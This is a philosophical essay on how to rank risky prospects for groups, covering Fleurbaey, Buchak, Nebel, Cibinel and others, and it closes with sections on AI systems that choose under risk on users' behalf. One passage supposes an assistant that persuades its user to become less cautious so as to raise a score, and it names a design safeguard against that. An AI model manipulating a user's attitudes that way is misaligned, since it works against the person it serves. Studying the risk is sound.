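On Fleurbaey's criterion, the shared gamble of 4 or 0 is as good as a sure 2, and the shared gamble of 5 or 0 is better. The gamble that always leaves one person at 0 is much worse. The sum of square roots is the same for the two gambles with 4s and 0s, because it doesn't depend on whether people win together or at each other's expense.

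This matters for public safety. Suppose a hazard gives Ann and Bob each an even chance of dying, and each has a welfare level of 4 if they live and 0 if they die. The prospect is worth 1 if exactly one of them will die, 1.5 if their risks are independent, and 2 if they will live or die together. The expected number of deaths is one in all three cases, but removing the hazard does the most good in the first, where someone is certain to die. Some people think society should instead try above all to avoid losing everyone at once. Fleurbaey suspects that they are worrying about later generations who would never be born, whereas his population already includes everyone whose welfare is at stake.

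### Why a unanimous preference can mislead

In the choice between (3, 3) and the gamble on (8, 0) or (0, 8), the square-root criterion gives the gamble a value of 2 and so ranks it below (3, 3), even though Ann and Bob both prefer the gamble. Fleurbaey's reason is that an observer who knew how the coin would land would see one winner and one loser. We already know before the coin lands that someone will get 0, and who it is makes no difference to an impartial judge. Ann and Bob agree only because neither knows who it will be. Economists normally give informed preferences precedence over uninformed ones, and the person who ends up with 0 would have preferred the sure option.

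When Ann and Bob will both get the same outcome, the same reasoning doesn't justify overriding their preferences. Nobody knows what the final distribution will be, so society has no information that they lack.

One could reply that people who choose to gamble should bear the results. Fleurbaey answers that a person may be responsible for the risks she takes but isn't responsible for her luck. This seems right, though he admits he has no full theory of responsibility for risk.

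He also shows that society can respect people's expectations in many cases without perfect equality. Suppose we apply the Pareto principle whenever, within each prospect, the order of people from worst off to best off stays the same in every state. The only rules that also satisfy dominance, impartiality and continuity are those that attach fixed weights to ranks and then take an ordinary expected value over states. The ¾–¼ rule is one of them. So Buchak's weights for distributions fit Fleurbaey's framework, provided that society doesn't also apply a cautious risk function to the states.

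### People whom the choice does not affect

An awkward consequence of the criterion is that the level of someone unaffected by a choice can reverse the ranking of the options. Suppose Ann can have either 2 for certain or an even chance of 4.5 or 0, while Bob's level is the same either way. If Bob is at 0, the square-root criterion gives the gamble a value of 0.56 and the sure option 0.5, so the gamble is better. If Bob is at 2, the values are 1.81 and 2, so the sure option is better.

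In real life, only the dead face no risk. Adler, Bossert and colleagues (2025), in *Ex post approaches to prioritarianism and sufficientarianism*, point out that if the welfare of the dead counts, discovering that Cleopatra had a miserable life could change the case for a policy today.

Could we simply add a principle that protects groups like Ann's? Suppose society must respect the preferences of any subgroup whose members all face the same risk, as long as everyone else's level is fixed. Fleurbaey shows that this is incompatible with dominance and any aversion to inequality. His example, with small numbers filled in, has these prospects:

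| Prospect | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Ann gambles alone | (4.01, 2) | (0.01, 2) |
| Nobody gambles | (2, 2) | (2, 2) |
| Ann and Bob share a gamble | (2.99, 2.99) | (0.99, 0.99) |

Ann expects 2.01 if she gambles alone, so by the new principle this is better than nobody gambling. Nobody gambling is better than the shared gamble, from which each person expects only 1.99. So Ann's gambling alone must be better than the shared gamble. But by dominance the shared gamble should rank higher, because its equally distributed equivalent is higher in both states (2.99 against 2.92 on heads, and 0.99 against 0.57 on tails).

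Fleurbaey's fourth theorem generalises the example. Anyone who accepts dominance and the subgroup principle must rank prospects by a weighted sum of people's expected levels, which is weighted utilitarianism. The result is stronger than Harsanyi's because both premises are weaker. The point about the informed observer doesn't answer the theorem either, since the members of the subgroup win or lose together. Fleurbaey calls the theorem a serious challenge to his approach and to inequality aversion in general.

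His best reply is that the dependence on other people's levels is less strange than it looks. With the rank-weighted rules, a generation that is sure to stay above its ancestors can take any risk it likes. The ancestors' level matters only if bad luck could push the generation below it, and many people who care about sustainability already worry about that. He adds that Bob's level gives us some information, because if Bob is at 2, the worst-off person can't end up above 2 however well Ann does. He also expects that leaving past generations out of the calculation would rarely lead to inconsistent plans. Finally, letting people take a risk may be better than stopping them, even if it creates regrettable inequality.

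These replies will persuade people who already think that falling behind others matters. Prioritarians deny that it does, and Adler and colleagues give up Pareto for equal risk instead. They prove that no ranking can at once ignore unaffected people, be indifferent between equally shared risks with the same expected level, and favour equality when totals are the same in every state. They also argue that Fleurbaey respects individuals less than he appears to. If Bob wins on tails instead of heads, (4, 4) or (0, 0) becomes (4, 0) or (0, 4). His chances and Ann's stay the same, but the value on Fleurbaey's criterion falls from 2 to 1.

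Fleurbaey intends that fall, so it hardly refutes his criterion. Refusing Ann and Bob a gamble that both want and that can't make them unequal seems harder to defend than counting Bob's level. But the theorem means that people who favour equality must accept one of these consequences.

### Three ways to extend Buchak's view

Buchak doesn't say how to rank uncertain policies. In *Relative priority* she sets them aside and treats the ranking of distributions whose outcomes are certain as more fundamental. Nebel examines the natural ways of extending her view to uncertain policies. He supposes that Cat and Dan are both cautious and that society is equally cautious. With r(p) = p², the ¾–¼ weights apply to two equally likely states as well as to two people.

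| Prospect | State 1 (Cat, Dan) | State 2 (Cat, Dan) | Rank-weighted value in each state | REU for Cat, Dan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | (32, 32) | (56, 24) | 32, 32 | 38, 26 |
| D | (32, 28) | (60, 32) | 29, 39 | 39, 29 |
| E | (24, 32) | (56, 32) | 26, 38 | 32, 32 |
| F | (52, 24) | (24, 52) | 31, 31 | 31, 31 |

One method is to apply rank weights to the people in each state and then apply REU to the results. C is worth 32 in both states. D is worth ¾ × 29 + ¼ × 39 = 31.5, so society chooses C. But Cat and Dan both prefer D, so society violates ex ante Pareto to avoid a risk that no individual bears. Their preference doesn't depend on REU, because D gives each of them at least as good a chance of reaching any given level as C does.

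We could instead calculate each person's REU first and then apply rank weights to the people. This method respects ex ante Pareto, but it ranks E (32) above D (31.5) even though D is better in both states. In state 1 the better-off person has 32 under either policy, but the worse-off person has 28 with D and 24 with E. In state 2 Cat is better off with D and Dan is no worse off. Nebel adds that if Cat and Dan could learn the true state by turning over a napkin, society would have to refuse to look, since looking would lead it to choose D.

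Neither method is what a chooser behind the veil would use. She doesn't know which state is the true one or which person she is, and has no reason to deal with one question before the other. She has an equal chance of being Cat in state 1, Dan in state 1, Cat in state 2 and Dan in state 2. Applying REU once to these four possibilities, she gives the worst 7/16 of the weight, the next 5/16, then 3/16, and the best 1/16. For F this yields

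(7 × 24 + 5 × 24 + 3 × 52 + 1 × 52) / 16 = 31,

whereas C and E each get 30. So she prefers F to both. Yet C has a better distribution than F in each state, by 32 to 31, and E gives Cat and Dan a higher REU than F, again by 32 to 31. The veil method therefore violates both statewise dominance and ex ante Pareto. The violation of dominance is especially awkward for Buchak, because the weights that make C better in each state are the ones that the veil was supposed to justify.

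### Why the conflicts arise

Nebel shows that the problem comes from non-separability, not from these particular weights. In rank-weighted utilitarianism, the comparison between two distributions can depend on people who fare the same in both.

Suppose two people can have (32, 32) or (16, 64), and two others are at 32 each. With Nebel's weights for four people, the equal pair is better, by 32 to 27. If the others are at 80 each, the unequal pair is better, by 47 to 44, because the person at 64 is no longer the best off and her level gets more weight. Now suppose a coin toss decides whether the others are at 32 or 80. One policy gives the first two people the equal pair when the others are at 32 and the unequal pair when they are at 80. The opposite policy is worse in both states. But each person has the same chances under either policy, so by ex ante Pareto the policies are equally good.

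Fleurbaey faces this conflict too, but he can explain why he sides with dominance. He cares about the final distribution, and he thinks people's preferences under ignorance matter less when we already know what that distribution will be.

Buchak can't easily use this explanation. She denies that inequality is bad in itself, and she defends the veil by saying that we should be able to justify a policy to each person. Nobody could reject D as too risky, while Cat and Dan could both reasonably reject C. Fleurbaey's criterion doesn't support choosing C either. If society takes the ordinary expected value of the rank-weighted results, D gets 34 and C gets 32. His broader Pareto principle also favours D, because Dan is never ahead of Cat in either prospect.

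Buchak's most promising option may be to use the veil only for distributions that involve no uncertainty, and to adopt Fleurbaey's average over states when results are uncertain. But then she could no longer tell citizens that they would have chosen the uncertain policy themselves from behind the veil. She would also need to explain why a chooser who is cautious about who she is should be neutral about what will happen. Nebel's objection looks strong against using the veil to get from REU to rank-weighted utilitarianism, though he doesn't claim to refute either view.

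### A weaker Pareto condition

Rejecting ex ante Pareto, as many egalitarians already do, would not help a defender of REU much, because *Impartial Evaluation under Ambiguity* (Bradley 2022) uses a more limited Pareto condition. It applies only if, in every state, the two prospects give the same levels reshuffled between people, or if both prospects leave everyone equal in every state. In these cases, a concern for equality gives no reason to override what is better for each person.

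We can see the effect by giving Ann and Bob the preferences that Allais described:

| Option | Probability 10% | Probability 1% | Probability 89% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 2) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| B | (2, 1) | (0, 1) | (1, 0) |

Ann faces the first of Allais's two choices and Bob the second. With r(p) = p² both prefer A, so by Bradley's condition A is better. But in every state the two options give the same levels, either to the same people or swapped between Ann and Bob. An impartial judge who accepts dominance must therefore call them equally good. Bradley shows that any violation of the sure-thing principle, or any aversion to ambiguity, leads to a contradiction of this kind.

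A defender of REU could still say that Ann's gain is Bob's loss in each state where the options differ, so their agreement again depends on ignorance. Bradley replies that this treats the harm of bearing uncertainty as morally irrelevant, which is odd for someone who thinks caution about uncertainty is reasonable. His argument does not undermine Fleurbaey's criteria, because Fleurbaey assumes that individuals follow expected utility. Bradley's premises also imply that a prospect must be exactly as good for Ann as it would be for Bob, which rules out differences in their attitudes to risk.

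## Acting for people with different attitudes to risk, and what it means for AI systems

So far we have assumed that everyone has the same attitude to risk. When attitudes differ, ex ante Pareto can conflict with statewise dominance even if society doesn't care about equality.

Suppose Ann is cautious, with r(p) = p², and Bob is bold, with r(p) = √p. A fair coin decides the results of two options:

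| Option | Heads (Ann, Bob) | Tails (Ann, Bob) | REU for Ann | REU for Bob |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | (5, 10) | (5, 0) | 5 | 7.07 |
| Q | (10.1, 5.1) | (0.1, 5.1) | 2.6 | 5.1 |

Ann and Bob both prefer P, which gives Ann a sure thing and Bob a gamble. But however the coin lands, Q yields the same two levels as P, swapped between Ann and Bob and each raised by 0.1. An impartial judge must consider that an improvement in both states, so by dominance society should choose Q.

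The philosopher Simon Blessenohl raised this dilemma in 2020. *Risk Attitudes and Justifiability to Each* (Cibinel 2022) summarises it as a choice we sometimes face between an option that everyone disprefers and one that is sure to turn out worse than an alternative.

Inequality can't explain the conflict, because the gap between Ann and Bob is 5 in every cell of the table. REU can't explain it either, because Ann and Bob can both still prefer P when they maximise expected utility. They do so if Ann's utility is the square root of her welfare and Bob's is the square of his (2.24 to 1.75 for Ann, 50 to 26 for Bob). Harsanyi avoids the conflict only if he also equates utility with welfare, which makes everyone neutral about risks to their own welfare.

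The stakes can also be larger. If Q added 2 to each level instead of 0.1, Ann would still prefer P by 5 to 4.5 and Bob by 7.07 to 7, even though Q would give them a total of 4 more in each state.

Fleurbaey's reason for overriding unanimous preferences partly applies here. Someone who knew how the coin would land would always see that Q makes one person better off, Ann if it lands heads and Bob if it lands tails. But in Fleurbaey's own cases, the gamble everyone preferred also made society more unequal. Here the only reason to overrule Ann and Bob is the bonus, and a bonus of 0.1 seems a poor reason to make Ann gamble and keep Bob from gambling.

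### Counting more than welfare

Cibinel proposes to resolve the dilemma by considering people's complaints. On tails, P leaves Bob at 0, but he favoured the gamble and can hardly object to having been given it. Q leaves Ann at 0.1 because of a gamble she opposed. If a justified complaint makes an outcome worse, Q may no longer have the better result on tails, in which case we can choose P without violating dominance.

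This means giving up welfarism, the view that the value of an outcome depends only on how well off people are in it. Cibinel (2024), in *Welfare and autonomy under risk*, argues that anyone who accepts ex ante Pareto has to give it up anyway. He compares a sure (5, 5) with an even chance of (10, 0) or (0, 10). If both people are bold, they prefer the gamble, so by Pareto it is better. The gamble can only be better if one of its outcomes is better than (5, 5). By impartiality its two outcomes are equally good, so (10, 0) is better than (5, 5). If both people are cautious, the same steps show that (5, 5) is better than (10, 0). The welfare levels are the same in both cases, so the value of the outcomes must depend on something other than welfare.

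The argument works only if more than one attitude to risk is reasonable and everyone has the same evidence. It also applies the Pareto principle to a gamble that creates inequality, a use of the principle that Fleurbaey would not allow.

Cibinel examines two theories that give up welfarism. He calls the first the Risk-Priority View, and thinks Harsanyi would end up holding it if he kept his premises but conceded to Sen that utility need not equal welfare. On this view, society adds up people's utilities, and each person's utility function reflects her own attitude to risk. In one of his examples, welfare levels of 0, 2, 5 and 10 have utilities of 0, 2, 5 and 10 for a neutral person and 0, 3, 5 and 8 for a cautious one. If only one of them can gain, the view favours the cautious person when the gain is from 0 to 2 and the neutral person when it is from 0 to 10. Nobody faces any risk in these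 choices, so it is hard to see why attitudes to risk should settle them.

A defender could answer that both people would agree to the policy in advance. Suppose Ann and Bob are equally likely to both be at 0 or both be at 8, and in either case one of them can be given 2 more. They could toss a coin to decide who gets it, or they could agree that Ann gets it when they are badly off and Bob gets it when they are well off. Under the agreement, Ann has an even chance of 2 or 8, and Bob has an even chance of 0 or 10. With the risk functions above, both prefer the agreement to the coin (3.5 to 2.75 for Ann, 7.07 to 6.97 for Bob).

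This answer is clever, but it faces the same objection as Harsanyi's great lottery of life, because Bob may in fact be at 0 and never have had a chance of being at 8.

The second theory is the Unanimity Rule, on which one option is at least as good as another only if everyone considers it at least as good. It ranks outcomes in the same order as the options that produced them. The rule fully respects people's choices but ignores how their lives go. If everyone preferred a gamble and it ruined them all, the rule ranks their ruin above any result of the option they turned down, even one in which they would all have flourished.

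Cibinel proves that some version of one of these problems is unavoidable. Any theory that keeps dominance and ex ante Pareto must either let attitudes to risk break ties between people when nothing is uncertain, or rank one outcome above another even though each person is equally well off in both. He adds, citing Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell, that if a theory of the second kind has continuous rankings, it will sometimes prefer an outcome that is worse for everybody.

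The complaints account seems to face a mild form of this last problem. If avoiding Ann's complaint is worth anything, it should be worth some very small loss of welfare to everyone. Many people would accept that, and it is much less extreme than preferring universal ruin.

### The same conflict for a single person

Fleurbaey could try to avoid all this by applying the Pareto principle only when everyone will fare equally well. But Fleurbaey and Zuber (2020), in *A new puzzle in the social evaluation of risk*, show that differences in attitude cause trouble even there, and even when we are judging how well off one person is. They consider three principles:

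- **Dominance.** If one person's situation is at least as good as another's in every state, her prospect is at least as good.
- **Respect for preferences.** If someone prefers one prospect to another, she is better off with it.
- **Irrelevance of risk attitudes without risk.** Two people who have the same sure result, and who rank sure results in the same way, are equally well off whatever they think of risk.

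Suppose Carol and Dave care only about income and have the same needs. Carol's utility is the square root of her income, so she is indifferent between a sure $40,000 and an even chance of $90,000 or $10,000. Dave is neutral about risk, so he prefers the gamble. The irrelevance principle implies that Carol and Dave are equally well off if each has $90,000, and likewise if each has $10,000. Dominance then implies that the gamble leaves them equally well off, and so does the sure $40,000. But the gamble and the sure $40,000 are equally good for Carol, so they must also be equally good for Dave, which contradicts his preference for the gamble.

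We could drop dominance and measure a prospect by its certainty equivalent, the sure income that the person finds equally good. Fleurbaey and Zuber compare an even chance of $10,000 or $40,000 for someone like Carol with an even chance of $9,000 or $37,000 for someone like Dave. The certainty equivalent is $22,500 for Carol and $23,000 for Dave, so Dave counts as better off even though he will have less money whatever happens. On this measure, a government could have reason to plan an education programme that makes the next generation bolder at that generation's expense, while knowing that the government would want to cancel the programme once the uncertainty was over. Fleurbaey and Zuber think this is probably the least appealing option.

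Alternatively, we could respect preferences only between sure results and evaluate everyone's risks with a common utility function. This overrules Carol's own attitude to risk. If she is very cautious and the common function is risk-neutral, it will greatly overstate how well off she is when she faces a large possible loss. Someone also has to choose the function, and Fleurbaey and Zuber know of no theory about which functions would be reasonable.

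The remaining option is to let attitudes to risk count even when there is no risk. Fleurbaey and Zuber suggest treating caution as a burden, so that Carol is worse off than Dave at any given income. Cibinel gives a good counterexample. Suppose you know that someone is in pain and you care only about her welfare. You would rather learn that the pain is mild and she is cautious than that it is severe and she is bold, however large the difference in caution. Fleurbaey and Zuber consider both treating caution as a burden and using the common utility function reasonable. The common function looks better for comparing how well off people are, but it is a bad guide to what Carol would want done with her own money.

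Their earlier method for groups, in *Fair management of social risk* (2016), finds the equally distributed equivalent in each state and then adds up people's own evaluations of the resulting shared prospect. The second step could presumably allow non-expected-utility preferences, since people who follow REU also prefer a shared prospect that is better in every state. The method still selects Q over P, because it considers people's attitudes to risk only after ranking the distributions.

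### Could society use an average attitude?

A natural compromise is to make society about as cautious as its members are on average. Dietrich (2025), in *Welfare vs. Utility*, proposes a version of utilitarianism that does this, which he calls risk-impartial. He objects that Harsanyi implicitly makes society neutral about risks to welfare, which overrules the attitudes of people who aren't neutral.

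But we can also overrule them by using an average attitude. Ann's r(½) is 0.25 and Bob's is 0.71, so the average is 0.48. If we apply it to their total welfare, P is worth 9.8 and Q is worth 10. Any other average would also favour Q, because Q's total is higher in both states.

Hayashi (2020), in *Can we have a sensible definition of collective risk aversion?*, shows that the difficulty is general. He requires society to become more cautious when its members do, and to respect their unanimous preferences. If the members' rankings of sure outcomes are held fixed, society's ranking of risky prospects must then always match that of one particular individual, whatever the members' attitudes to risk. So a compromise that responds to everyone's caution must sometimes violate unanimous preferences.

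### AI systems as proxies

Software that invests, drives or shops for people also chooses between prospects on their behalf. Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024), in *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, ask which attitudes to risk should guide such systems. Most people are somewhat averse to risk in most circumstances, which suggests that a system acting for them should be too. But Clatterbuck and colleagues think this depends partly on what attitudes to risk are and why they matter to people, and partly on the relationship between the system and its user. There is a stronger reason for an assistant to copy Ann's caution if it manages her savings as her stand-in than if it is a ready-made product she chose because she liked how it handles risk.

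In *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, Thoma (2022) asks on whose behalf an artificial agent chooses, a question she calls the moral proxy problem. The agent might act for an individual user, or for the designers and regulators who control many such agents at once. Engineers normally build agents to be neutral about risk in pursuing their goals. Thoma argues that an agent acting for a user should instead reflect considered human judgements about the user's situation, which are often cautious, or at least let the user set the level of caution. She argues that neutrality is the only reasonable policy for designers and regulators, because it almost certainly produces better aggregate results over many choices.

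Suppose, for example, that an assistant makes 100 independent choices for Ann, each between a sure 0.4 and an even chance of 1 or 0. Each gamble on its own is worth only 0.25 to her, so an assistant that applies her attitude to risk to each choice separately will always take the sure option and end up with 40. But if it gambles every time, it has a 98% chance of getting at least 40, and Ann's REU for the whole series is about 47, so she would want it to gamble. A good proxy for Ann therefore has to consider its choices together, even though it acts only for her.

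Now suppose that each choice concerns a different user, all of them as cautious as Ann. The totals are the same, but about half the users get nothing, and all of the users would have refused the gamble. A utilitarian designer will still gamble, but one who uses Buchak's weights for distributions won't, because a population with half its members at 1 and half at 0 is worth 0.25 per person. So the designer's point of view doesn't seem to justify neutrality unless good and bad luck even out for each user, or we are willing to set one user's gains against another's losses. The risks must also be largely independent, which they wouldn't be if every agent traded in the same falling market.

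### One user whose attitude is known

The philosophical proposals mostly agree here. Buchak's Risk Principle and Thoma's view of an agent as the user's proxy both imply that the system should use the risk attitude of the person it is choosing for. The conflict between Carol and Dave doesn't arise, because the system never has to compare people with different attitudes.

However, the problem could arise if the system can change its user's attitude to risk. This is an inference from Fleurbaey and Zuber's education programme. An assistant whose goal is to raise Carol's certainty equivalent could persuade her to become neutral about risk, even if her possible outcomes fell from $10,000 or $40,000 to $9,000 or $37,000. To prevent this, designers could have the system evaluate options by the attitude Carol had before the system intervened.

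The system also shouldn't copy every quirk in her behaviour. Fleurbaey and Zuber want to respect the best evaluation of a person's interests, so they set aside reactions such as loss aversion and a bias towards the status quo. Clatterbuck and colleagues warn that a system calibrated to a reckless user may be a serious threat, and ask what guardrails there should be. The Risk Principle seems to imply that deferring to a bold user is appropriate only for the risks she bears herself. If her car drives aggressively, it puts pedestrians at risk, so their attitudes matter too.

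### One user whose attitude is unknown

Under Buchak's Risk Principle, the system should now be as cautious as is reasonable. Thoma describes an alternative in which designers try to match their best estimate of users' considered values. The two proposals lead to different choices when most users are bold, because Buchak's default does not follow the majority.

Buchak's default is easier to accept for an occasional choice with high stakes than for a system that makes thousands of routine ones. If the user is risk-neutral, she loses 0.1 on average each time the system takes the sure 0.4. An acquaintance with a hurt shoulder may need treatment at once, but software can often ask its user what she wants and learn from what she has accepted before. So a reasonable reading of the principle for AI is that the system should be cautious until it knows more about the user's attitude to risk, and should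 try to find out when asking is easy.

Some of the people an AI system affects don't exist yet, so it can't ask them about their attitudes to risk. In *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future*, Mogensen discusses and objects to the claim that this ignorance should make us risk-avoidant in decisions that mainly affect future people. Others have used the claim to argue that preventing human extinction is less desirable than it seems, because humanity's continued survival is itself a significant risk. At the very least, a default of risk avoidance meant for helping a stranger with a sore shoulder needs a separate defence before anyone builds it into a system that advises on long-term policy.

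### Many users at once

If each user's results depend only on her own system's choices, every user can have her own setting. Thoma connects this with liberal neutrality, the idea that companies and policymakers should not impose one view where reasonable people disagree. When systems interact, individual settings can make everyone worse off. She cites an argument by Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller that drivers might each choose a selfish setting for their self-driving cars even though they would all prefer everyone to have an altruistic one. A common setting is then in each driver's interest, and the designer's and the user's points of view largely agree.

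They don't coincide if one system has to choose between P and Q for Ann and Bob together. Suppose it predicts the results, scores each result impartially by the welfare levels alone, and maximises the expected score. As long as higher levels raise the score, it will choose Q, however strongly both users prefer P. Learning their attitudes to risk more accurately won't change its choice, because the score doesn't depend on them.

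To choose P, the system would have to follow one of the theories that give up welfarism. Under the Risk-Priority View, it would score each user's welfare with a function that depends on her attitude to risk. But it would then also use these attitudes to decide who gets a scarce good when nothing is uncertain. Users would therefore have a reason to misreport their attitudes, for instance by pretending to be cautious when small benefits go to cautious people first.

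The complaints account would instead have the system keep track of which risks each user was willing to take, and count it against an outcome if someone did badly because of a risk she had opposed. This seems more promising for a system that serves a household or a team, since the system can ask the members before it acts. It is less useful to a public agency whose software affects millions of people, most of whom have never told the agency what risks they would accept.
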